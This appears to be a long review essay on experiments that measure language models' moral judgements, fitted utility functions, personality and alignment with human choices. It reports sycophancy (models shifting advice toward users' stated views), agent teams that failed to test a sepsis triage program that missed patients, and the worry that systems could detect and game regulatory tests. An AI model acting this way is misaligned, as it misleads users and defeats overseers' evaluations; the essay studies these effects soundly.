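Language models learn from text that includes psychology papers, textbooks and discussions of famous puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues note that earlier models showed many human-like biases, which have largely disappeared in later ones. The later models may reason better, or they may have learned the published answers. To tell which, researchers need new puzzles with the same structure as the famous ones but a different story.

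Leakage can also make a model look more human than it is. Many published texts describe people refusing an offer of $2 out of $10, and a model that refuses may be reproducing those texts. Researchers can reduce this risk by changing the sums and renaming the moves. The effect of leakage also depends on what they measure. Tennant and colleagues used dilemmas that had been public for up to two years, but they measured whether a model's verdict stayed the same when irrelevant details changed. Memorising a verdict should make a model more consistent, so leakage is a poor explanation for the inconsistency they found.

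### Whether the test measures the property

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. One threat to construct validity is the gap between competence (what a model can do) and performance (what it does in a particular test).

A length limit may have affected GPT-4o's choices in Lu and colleagues' experiment. They limited its answers to 20 characters, which left it no room to work through the payoffs, and discarded the 3.2% of answers that broke the format, for instance by starting with reasoning. GPT-4o's choices depended little on the payoffs, while o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, played much as a self-interested player should. The models differ in other ways too, so the limit may not be the cause. Running GPT-4o with room to reason would help to show whether it is.

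Scoring can also introduce errors into a test. Researchers often use one language model to grade another, which *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares, for moral sensitivity, to "having the students mark each other's homework". It proposes checking instead whether a model picks out the same moral features in two stories that share them, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But a model that recited the same stock concerns about every story would pass, so the test also needs pairs of stories that differ morally.

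### Questionnaires and behaviour

The cheapest test is to ask the model about itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, examined whether the answers predict anything. They gave 12 models, all trained to follow instructions, a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. The models also did tasks adapted from research on people:

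- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- For social bias, it matched names typical of different groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice. One score compared its confidence with its accuracy, and another compared the two statements.
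- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion in front. The score was whether it switched.

Earlier research on people suggests which traits should go with which behaviours, such as extraversion with more risk-taking. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. One large model, Qwen3 235B, was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, neither clearly better than chance.

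The results for single models are weaker evidence than they look. Questionnaire scores vary between people mainly because people differ, whereas one model's scores vary from run to run because of sampling, temperature and small changes to the prompt. There is little reason to expect a run in which the model happened to rate itself more extraverted to match a separate run in which it turned over more cards. The single-model results could therefore be near chance even if the questionnaires captured real differences between models.

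Han and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait deliberately. They told models to adopt an agreeable personality, then tried to identify from the models' scores which runs had received that instruction. Each standard deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had received it by 37 to 81, depending on the wording. For sycophancy, the multiplier was between 0.95 and 1.4, and mostly indistinguishable from 1. The instruction therefore changed the models' self-reports far more than whether they gave in to a user.

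The task names may also be misleading. The "honesty" scores measure overconfidence, which is being mistaken about what one knows. That is different from lying, so the scores may have little to do with whether a model deceives anyone. The models are also now old, and none was built to reason at length before answering. Still, watching what a newer model does is a better guide to its behaviour than giving it a questionnaire.

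### Advice that depends on the order of the reasons

Tennant and colleagues tested the moral advice that language models give in conversation. They used 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, half of them everyday problems and half riskier situations that an AI agent might face. A scripted user described the dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the reasons, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user had already stated a view, and whether a new consideration came up later. They ran every combination on four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro), for a total of 48,000 conversations. A language model scored each reply from −1, "definitely do not do it", to 1, "definitely do it". It gave exactly the same score as human raters 86% of the time, and the humans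 matched each other 94% of the time.

Swapping the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The recommendation tended to follow the later reason when the two came in separate messages, but order made no significant difference when both came in one message. Splitting the reasons across two messages instead of one reversed the recommendation in 10 to 24% of cases.

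The models passed the basic checks, as talk about the weather had no effect and a relevant new fact moved the advice on everyday dilemmas by up to 0.66 points. When the user stated a view at the start, GPT and the two Gemini models moved towards it by 2 to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude did not move significantly. After the user stated a preferred choice, replies also contained more language justifying it. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, because the reasons shift along with the verdict.

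Some of the reversals are probably noise. To save money, the researchers ran each conversation only once, so nobody knows how often the advice would have reversed if the same conversation were repeated. Noise can't explain all of them, because it would not consistently favour the later reason, or do so only when the reasons were given in separate messages. The researchers also chose finely balanced dilemmas, so a small shift could turn a weak yes into a weak no.

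Tennant and colleagues compare reversing a moral judgement when the considerations are reordered to claiming that 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. That seems too harsh, since someone who explains why she should report her boss and adds in her next message that she would lose her job may be hinting at what matters most to her. But many people mention things in whatever order they come to mind, and they would be surprised to learn that the order changed the advice. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) leaves open how far a model's moral judgement should depend on context.

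### Fitting a utility function to GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues went further than looking for inconsistency. They wanted to express the values implied by GPT-4o's choices in the form economists use for people, and then to change those values.

The study used the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game, simplified to two options at each step. Trustees returned a set share or kept everything, and proposers offered an even split or a fixed uneven one. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. Each game had six sets of payoffs, in points that stood for imaginary money. GPT-4o stated what it would do in each role and how often it expected others to do the same. The human data came from an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger.

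In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated on the first move 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and returned a partner's cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. As the payoffs changed, people's first-move cooperation ranged from 18% to 43%, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%.

GPT-4o's willingness to cooperate with a partner who had already defected depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. It cooperated 2% of the time under instructions adapted for a language model and 95% of the time under the instructions originally written for people. Lu and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively similar under both, but in this respect the model's behaviour differed greatly.

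The utility function they fitted extends Fehr and Schmidt's:

U = (1 − κ) · E[own payoff] + κ · E[own payoff if the other player acted as I do] − α · E[amount behind] − β · E[amount ahead]

E means the average over the ways the game could go, given the player's strategy and what she expects others to do. As before, α is the loss from being behind and β the loss from being ahead. The new term, κ, is the weight on the question "what if everyone did this?", which is associated with the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

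Suppose each player gets 75 points if both cooperate, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 10. A selfish second player whose partner has cooperated will defect, since 90 is more than 75. A Kantian second player instead considers what would happen if everyone followed the same strategy. If everyone cooperates in both roles, everyone gets 75. If everyone cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second, each player gets 90 half the time and 10 half the time, an average of 50. If she puts enough weight on this Kantian comparison (κ), she cooperates.

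To estimate the numbers, Lu and colleagues assume that a player picks strategy x with probability

e^(U(x)/λ) / Σ e^(U(x′)/λ)

where the sum runs over all available strategies and λ is the size of the random error. A computer searches for the α, β, κ and λ that make the observed choices most probable.

| | α (behind) | β (ahead) | κ (Kantian) | λ (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
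| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o after selfish training | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| GPT-4o after Kantian training | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

The last two rows come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Lu and colleagues made 400 examples for each of two characters, all using the prisoner's dilemma with random payoffs. The selfish character had α, β and κ set to 0, and the Kantian one had κ set to 0.5. Each example described a game, worked through the payoffs and ended with the best strategy for that character. In most examples, this strategy differed from what other types of player would do.

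The Kantian training seems to have taught the agent more than a general tendency to cooperate. The agent nearly always returned cooperation, but did so only 32% of the time under the one set of payoffs where mutual cooperation paid each player just 45. This fits the Kantian formula, because players who all cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second would earn an average of 50.

The selfish training worked less well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent stopped returning cooperation, as intended. But a player who wants only points should also keep everything in the trust game, and the agent returned money 55% of the time. In the ultimatum game, such a player should accept any offer of more than the 10 points it would get by refusing, but the agent refused every offer of 15. Without this training, o3-mini kept everything and accepted every offer.

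Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on tasks outside the games. When asked about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, both agents and the original GPT-4o always called sparing the pedestrians the moral choice, so their answers did not distinguish them. When asked how likely it was to buy a car that saves the most lives, the selfish agent averaged 20 out of 100 with a relative on board and 87.5 with a colleague. The standard deviation for the relative was 40, which is possible only if nearly every answer was 0 or 100, so 20 was not a typical answer. The Kantian agent's averages were nearly equal, at 66 and 67, but the original model's were already close, at 66 and 71, so this result is little evidence that the agent had become more principled.

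In a pricing game, two copies of an agent set prices as rival firms for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. Under a prompt that stressed long-run profit, the original model settled at about 1.84, the selfish agent at 1.73 and the Kantian agent at 1.64. Under a prompt that encouraged undercutting, their prices were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, respectively. The ranking was the same under both prompts, but it is only suggestive because each average comes from three runs and the rounds within a run depend on one another.

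The oddest result is that Kantian training raised the model's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) from 0.22 to 0.84, while leaving its factual accuracy about the same. It is unclear why training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas would do that. The Kantian reasoning may have carried over, or any training on careful worked examples might have helped. Testing a copy of the model trained on equally long examples with no moral content would show which explanation is right.

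### Estimates as a basis for regulation

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose that regulators use utility functions estimated from AI systems' choices. An accredited evaluator would have a system play games that match its job. A system that sets prices would play a pricing game, and one that manages other people's money would play a trust game. The evaluator would then fit a utility function, compare it with people's, and test whether it predicts the system's choices in situations the system had not met. The developer would not have to publish its code or training data. Chen, Hansen and Lu compare the evaluation to the stress tests that regulators give banks.

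A certificate would cover one version of a model with a particular system prompt (its standing instructions), set of tools and area of use. It would need renewing if any of these changed. If a certified system later caused harm, a court would presume that the developer had not been negligent unless someone showed otherwise. A stricter scheme would require insurance for high-impact systems, in the expectation that insurers would demand certificates.

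A developer might train its system to recognise the games and play them fairly. The evaluator would therefore keep the exact payoffs and stories secret, and would treat it as a warning sign if the system played fairly regardless of the payoffs. Chen, Hansen and Lu want the law to treat deliberate test detection the way it treats devices that let cars cheat on emissions tests.

The proposal is attractive mainly because it turns vague words into numbers that people can argue about. A safety board could say how much weight a benefits system should give to inequality, and citizens could object. But the numbers would have to be stable. The proposal cites a 2025 version of Lu and colleagues' experiment for GPT-4o's β of 0.67 and α of 0.18, and describes that α as close to the human level. In the 2026 version, β is 0.61 and α is 0.04. The β values roughly agree, but the α values would lead a regulator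 to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4o shows as much aversion to receiving less than others as people do.

The fitted function also probably does not show that GPT-4o has preferences, because fitting α, β and κ will produce some values for almost any set of choices. Lu and colleagues call theirs "pseudo-true values", meaning those that best fit the behaviour if the formula is assumed, and say these have no direct psychological meaning.

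For example, GPT-4o may simply follow the rule "cooperate unless the other player has defected". In the prisoner's dilemma with the lowest reward, when the other player cooperated, cooperating earned 45, while defecting earned 90 and put the player 80 ahead. With a β of 0.61, defecting was worth about 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41, less than 45, so the fitted function also predicts cooperation. The rule and the function make the same prediction for all six sets of payoffs. An easy experiment could distinguish them by lowering the payoff for cooperation to 30, where the rule predicts cooperation and the function predicts defection.

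If a function kept passing such tests in new games and under new wording, that would be good evidence of a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to choose in a certain way. GPT-4o's function does not meet this standard, because rewording the instructions changed the model's response to betrayal from one extreme to the other. Without assumptions about how people choose, their behaviour can't show much more than a disposition about their preferences either. A regulator who cares only how a pricing system sets prices may not need to know whether it has preferences, but the estimates would still have to predict its prices.

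### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

Researchers can borrow explanations from the study of people as well as games. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané proposed that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each feels less responsible. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents behave similarly.

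In the main task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many patients with sepsis to leave untreated to reduce costs.

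In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

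Srinivasan and colleagues looked for diffusion of responsibility by having another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all of this less often than single agents, although each team had nine agents that could have done it. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points.

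The coders may have just been following orders, since the manager had given each of them one part of the program. The remedies help to separate this explanation from diffusion of responsibility. In one version, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, whoever's part it was in. All eight then had permission to step in, but this did not reliably close the gap. As diffusion of responsibility would predict, giving the same responsibility to one named coder, the safety lead, worked better, though unevenly across models. Group chats and having agents review each other's work were also unreliable.

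The most reliable remedy was to have both a safety lead and a document, written by the manager at the start, that set out what the whole system had to do to be safe. The document alone barely changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of it.

Teams also did worse, by 3 to 17 points, on a second task, building a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Here testing, noticing and fixing explained less of the difference, only about 16%, which was not statistically significant. The combined remedy still closed most of the gap for most models. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the remedies at random, so they can say the remedies caused the improvement, but they can't be as sure why because they only observed the testing and fixing.

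All five models came from Anthropic, and teams of other companies' models may behave differently. Even among these five, a model's gap on one task poorly predicted its gap on the other. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news.

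## When an AI's decisions agree with people's

In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated on the first move about three times as often as people did, so the two plainly behaved differently. It is harder to establish that an AI system's decisions agree with people's, because "agree" can mean at least four things:

- **The same average.** Over all cases together, the AI chooses an option as often as people do.
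- **The same spread.** On each case, the AI's answers divide as people's do, for instance 60 to 40.
- **The same answer case by case.** The AI chooses what a person, or most people, would choose in that case.
- **The same reasons.** The AI reaches its answer because of the same considerations as people.

Suppose people would report a colleague for fraud but not for taking pens home. An AI that reported the pens and ignored the fraud would have the same average reporting rate as people but disagree with them on both cases.

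### Agreement by chance

Raw percentages of agreement can be misleading when one answer is common. Suppose people choose option A 90% of the time and so does an AI, but its choices have nothing to do with theirs. Both choose A in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both choose B in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree in 82% of cases by chance. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

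Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the AI and the people agree in 85% of cases, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. An AI that chose A every time would agree with people in 90% of cases but have a kappa of 0.

Matching the spread of people's answers can also reduce agreement with individuals. If 60% of people choose A in a dilemma with two options, an AI that always chooses A agrees with a randomly picked person 60% of the time. An AI that chooses A 60% of the time agrees only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Researchers who want to simulate a survey need the right spread. Choosing at random in the right proportions would be an odd goal when making a decision, though an adviser should probably know that people are divided.

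Language models tend to lose the variation in people's answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that larger models come close to people's average moral preferences but express them almost without exception, whereas people's answers are more graded. Training on human feedback may be part of the cause. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the reward model gives A a slightly higher score, and a language model trained only to score highly would then always answer A. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites evidence that this training narrows the range of opinions a model expresses, and that models predict people's opinions much less well after it than before.

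Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real moral dilemmas, each with many people's verdicts and their reasons in their own words. Models reproduced people's judgements where people largely agreed, but did much worse where people were divided. A model that always gave the majority's answer would produce this pattern. Its answers would differ from people's by 5 percentage points where 95% of people agree, and by 45 points where 55% agree.

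### Forty-one dilemmas

Agreement between an AI's decisions and people's matters to lawyers because a judge applies laws that other people made, and if she relies on an AI system's advice, she may bring in values the system picked up in training. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) examined this risk in *Human Realignment* using 41 moral dilemmas, many of them versions of the trolley problem. In the bystander version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. People typically think it permissible to pull the lever but not to push the man. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would favour saving the five in both cases. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties, may hold that nobody can trade one life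 against others.

Engel and colleagues put each dilemma to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini between 25 and 100 times per setting. People chose to intervene 52% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 did so 54% of the time, o3-mini 76% and GPT-4 79%.

GPT-3.5 looks close to people partly because the researchers counted every refusal to decide as a decision not to intervene. It refused 24% of the time, often explaining that a language model should not make such a choice. When it did decide, it chose to intervene 70% of the time. A model that declines the question therefore counts as agreeing with a person who leaves the lever alone because killing is wrong, though their reasons are very different.

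The models' decisions also agreed poorly with people's case by case. When people's intervention rate was 10 points higher in one dilemma than in another, the models' rate was only about 3 points higher.

However, the human baseline is weak. The answers for 27 of the dilemmas come from visitors to a website of joke trolley problems, such as whether to save five lobsters by running over a cat. The other 14 come from experiments by the legal scholar John Mikhail, some with very few participants. The 0% figure for the footbridge problem comes from only two people. Even if half of all people would push the man, two people picked at random would both refuse a quarter of the time. The test comparing people's 52% with the models' overall 64% counts each of the 41 human percentages about 500 times. This makes the difference look far more certain than it is, though GPT-4's 27-point gap is harder to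 dismiss.

Engel and colleagues conclude that the models are more utilitarian than people, but count every intervention as a utilitarian choice, even in a dilemma where pulling the lever saves the decider's best friend and kills five strangers.

### Telling a model which moral theory to follow

A model whose decisions differ from people's might still be useful to a judge if it followed the principles she gave it. Engel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three instructions. In one version, they told the model that human dignity is absolute and that the number of lives saved should not matter. In another, they told it to balance dignity against the number of lives saved, and in the last, to save as many lives as possible.

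| Instruction | GPT-3.5 refused to decide | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 69% | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and lives | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| Save the most lives | 5% | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4's answers changed little with the instructions. o3-mini followed the dignity instruction, but answered much the same when told to balance as when given no instruction. Engel and colleagues interpret this as ignoring the instruction to balance. They may be right, but nobody knows how often a model that balanced properly would intervene.

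GPT-4's answers to particular dilemmas are more informative. Under the dignity instruction, it always pulled the lever in the bystander problem and never pushed the man off the footbridge. Many deontologists would accept that combination, because the man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. But under the same instruction, GPT-4 always chose to have a surgeon kill a healthy patient and give her organs to five others, which few deontologists would accept. The wording may have contributed. The researchers added a closing line to some dilemmas so that the same two answers would fit all of them. For instance, they wrote that pulling the lever would save five patients, without mentioning the killing.

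The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how many people would intervene, on a scale from 0 (almost none) to 6 (almost all). People's actual choices averaged 3.27 on this scale. GPT-3.5 guessed 4.41 and GPT-4 guessed 3.24, so GPT-4 was about right on average, but its own choices were far from people's. Engel and colleagues compare GPT to an elitist ruler who imposes their will on the people. A simpler explanation is that the researchers asked GPT-4 what it would decide and did not instruct it to decide as most people would.

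These models are old. For the 2026 journal version, Engel and colleagues added four models from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions came closest to people's, according to the abstract reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo leaned strongly towards intervening and responded little to the instructions. Models also disagree with one another, so they can't all match people. In a benchmark described in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that broke a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 was the most guided by consequences among the leading models.

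### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is the best-known attempt to find out what people want a machine to do in such dilemmas. The website showed each visitor 13 accidents that a self-driving car could not avoid. For each accident, the visitor chose between two outcomes, one if the car swerved and the other if it stayed on course. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million of these decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

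The accidents varied nine factors: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, Awad and colleagues estimated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaging over the others. The figure for age was 0.49, which means that when visitors chose between young and elderly people, they spared the young about 75% of the time and the elderly about 25%.

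The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people and people of higher status. German ethical guidelines from 2017 forbid a car to distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues said that a government with such a rule should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they did not argue that governments should adopt all of the visitors' preferences.

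In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. They randomly assigned people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a simpler survey. In one version, participants had to choose which of two groups a car should kill, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other version added the option of treating both groups equally, and 97.9% chose it.

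Participants may have liked this option because it was the only one that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study in which the car would "decide who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only matters such as the number of lives to one that also considered age, sex and status.

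Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the new wording had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. Describing the same policy as an option to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would presumably reduce support further.

They also reported unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who had set a slider for each factor after making their choices, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Most of the preferences held up. Visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, younger people and legal crossers, and the most common setting for sex and fitness was equality, as one might expect from the weak preferences in the original data. The exception was status, where visitors had favoured people of high status in their choices but equality on the slider.

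Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own earlier choices, which would tend to make the two sets of answers agree. This makes their disagreement about status more convincing. Status is also the clearest case in which people's choices in the dilemmas are a bad guide to what they want a car to do. Age is still in dispute, since the slider users favoured the young, while about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment when their first survey offered it. People may not have a settled view on age.

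### Language models on the same dilemmas

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, which ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Most judged 10,000 accidents each, and those that reasoned at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto calculated the effect of each of the nine factors on a model's choices, as Awad and colleagues had done for people, and combined the differences into a single distance:

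D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the effect of a factor on the model's choices and h is its effect on people's. Larger models were closer to people, with the distance D roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces D by about 21%, and halving D requires a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation between models. Reasoning before answering also brought models closer to people, especially small models.

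Being closer to people in this sense may not make a model morally better. The human figures include the preference for saving people of high status, which people rejected when asked directly, so a model that ignores status gets a worse score. A model that followed the German guidelines and ignored age would have a distance of at least 0.49, however well it matched people on everything else. Small models may be far from people only because they respond haphazardly to the details of an accident. A model that answered at random would have an effect of zero for every factor, so it would be far from people without having any moral view.

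### The case against copying people

*Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2018), an early proposal in this field, drew on a trust game in which 46 trustees could either take $25 and give the investor $15, or keep $40 and give nothing. Thirty-one of them shared. Wang and colleagues calculated from this that being trustworthy was worth about $7 to a trustee, and suggested building such values into AI systems. But with that value, their model predicts that a trustee will keep everything about a third of the time, as the people did. Few people would want an assistant that cheats them as often as a stranger would. Some developers aim higher. According to The Decoder, the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those people usually expect of one another.

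Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, make a general argument against training AI systems to match observed behaviour before release. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers adjust AI systems to fit what they observe people choosing, for example through human feedback training.
2. The people and choices they observe are a distorted sample of the ones they care about, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the distortion.
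3. Even a complete record of people's choices would include mistakes that they would disown.
4. People's preferences change in response to AI systems, so the target moves.
5. No fair rule can turn everyone's conflicting preferences into a single ranking.
6. A system trained on such data absorbs these faults, and developers then find it hard to separate them from the rest of what it has learned.

Rodemann and colleagues conclude that developers should, where possible, train systems on explicit principles and correct them after release.

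Distorted samples are a familiar problem in surveys. Some people never respond, and others tend to agree with whatever the question suggests or pick the first option on a list. If busy people don't answer, a million answers can be as skewed as a thousand. Statisticians can often correct for this, but only by making assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Rodemann and colleagues count such assumptions as explicit principles and want developers to state them openly. Few supporters of human feedback training would object to that, so the two sides are closer on this point than the paper's title suggests.

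A circular preference is a good example of a mistake. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Someone could keep charging her a penny to swap her drink for one she prefers, and the swaps would never end. In experiments, people do choose in circles, especially when there are many options, even though they agree that they shouldn't. An AI that copied them would be copying what they regard as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal which choices are mistakes, but in this case people can say that their choices were mistaken.

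However, the rule against circular preferences gives very little guidance on what to prefer. Someone who always prefers more suffering to less is consistent. Developers would also need principles about honesty, harm and fairness, and someone would have to choose them. Rodemann and colleagues expect broad agreement on principles of rationality, but researchers have to ask people to know whether they agree on a principle.

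The claim that no fair rule exists rests on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose three people rank three options from best to worst. One ranks them ABC, another BCA, and the third CAB. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences go in a circle even though each person's are consistent. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group; the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets her way.

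Arrow's theorem assumes that the method uses only people's rankings. It no longer applies if developers also know how strongly people feel, and Rodemann and colleagues suggest using such information. But developers would have to get this information by observing people, so the theorem is as much a reason to collect better data about preferences as to rely on principles.

Rodemann and colleagues' own experiment has a similar problem, because the researchers decided which AI-generated text was better by asking people, as developers do in human feedback training. They compared two ways of choosing words from the same language model (GPT-2 XL, from 2019). One produced text statistically more like human writing, with a similarity score of 87 against 83. The other scored higher on a measure that rewards coherent text that doesn't repeat itself, and human judges found its text more coherent 66%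 of the time. This is good evidence that imitating what people write is not the way to please them.

Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that training on observed preferences can make a small model perform as well as a much larger one, and can fit a model to a particular group of users. They also consider the view that developers should give up alignment altogether because any human influence limits what an AI can discover. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and became stronger than a version that had studied them. But the rules of Go define winning, and nothing comparable defines a good answer to a moral dilemma.

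The argument shows that people's raw choices should not be the final standard. It is a weaker objection to using evidence about people at all, because that evidence can include what they think after reflection.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

Experimenters can try to measure such considered judgements by removing a known source of bias. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned this thought experiment into five studies with 2,508 participants in total.

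In the main task, members of a group harvested trees, some in full fields and others in sparse ones. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in deciding whom to help. It could maximise the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping people who already had good fields, or give priority to the worst off. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not.

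Participants who did not know their position chose more often than the others to help the worst off. Neither their politics nor their attitudes to risk adequately explained these choices, though a cautious person might choose this way in case they turned out to have a bad field. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. Later, participants learned how the AI's help would affect them and could choose again. Those who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep to their choice, even when changing it would have benefited them.

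That last finding is the best reason to think that the veil measures something more than a passing reaction. If people stand by a principle after learning how much they lose by it, there is more reason to use it to guide an AI than one they abandon. But the veil removes only one source of bias. Someone who doesn't know which field is hers may still misunderstand the game or be swayed by the wording. The participants also chose between just two principles for sharing out a harvest, so the results can't show what they would say about honesty or privacy. The experiment also assumes the philosophical claim that not knowing one's own position makes a judgement fairer.

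### Whose judgements count

People will still disagree after reflection, so an AI that agrees with people can then only agree with some of them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences in their place. Smart and colleagues add that research in the field hardly addresses whose values a system should follow.

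The choice of participants often determines whether an AI's decisions agree with people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, which came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. The Moral Machine drew respondents from far more of the world, but unevenly. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so in a simple average of all respondents, one country has over 4,000 times the influence of another. This imbalance matters because the countries fell into three groups with substantially different preferences. People from individualistic cultures, for example, were more inclined to save the larger number of people.

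An average can also hide disagreement between countries. Suppose that 90% of people in one country and 30% in another want a car to do A, and that the countries have equal populations. A car that always does A matches the preference of 60% of people overall. A car that follows the local majority matches 90% in the first country and 70% in the second, or 80% overall. Following local majorities produces more agreement, but it would also let a majority decide that cars in its country should value women's lives less than men's. Whether majorities should have that power is a moral question that can't be settled by measuring agreement.

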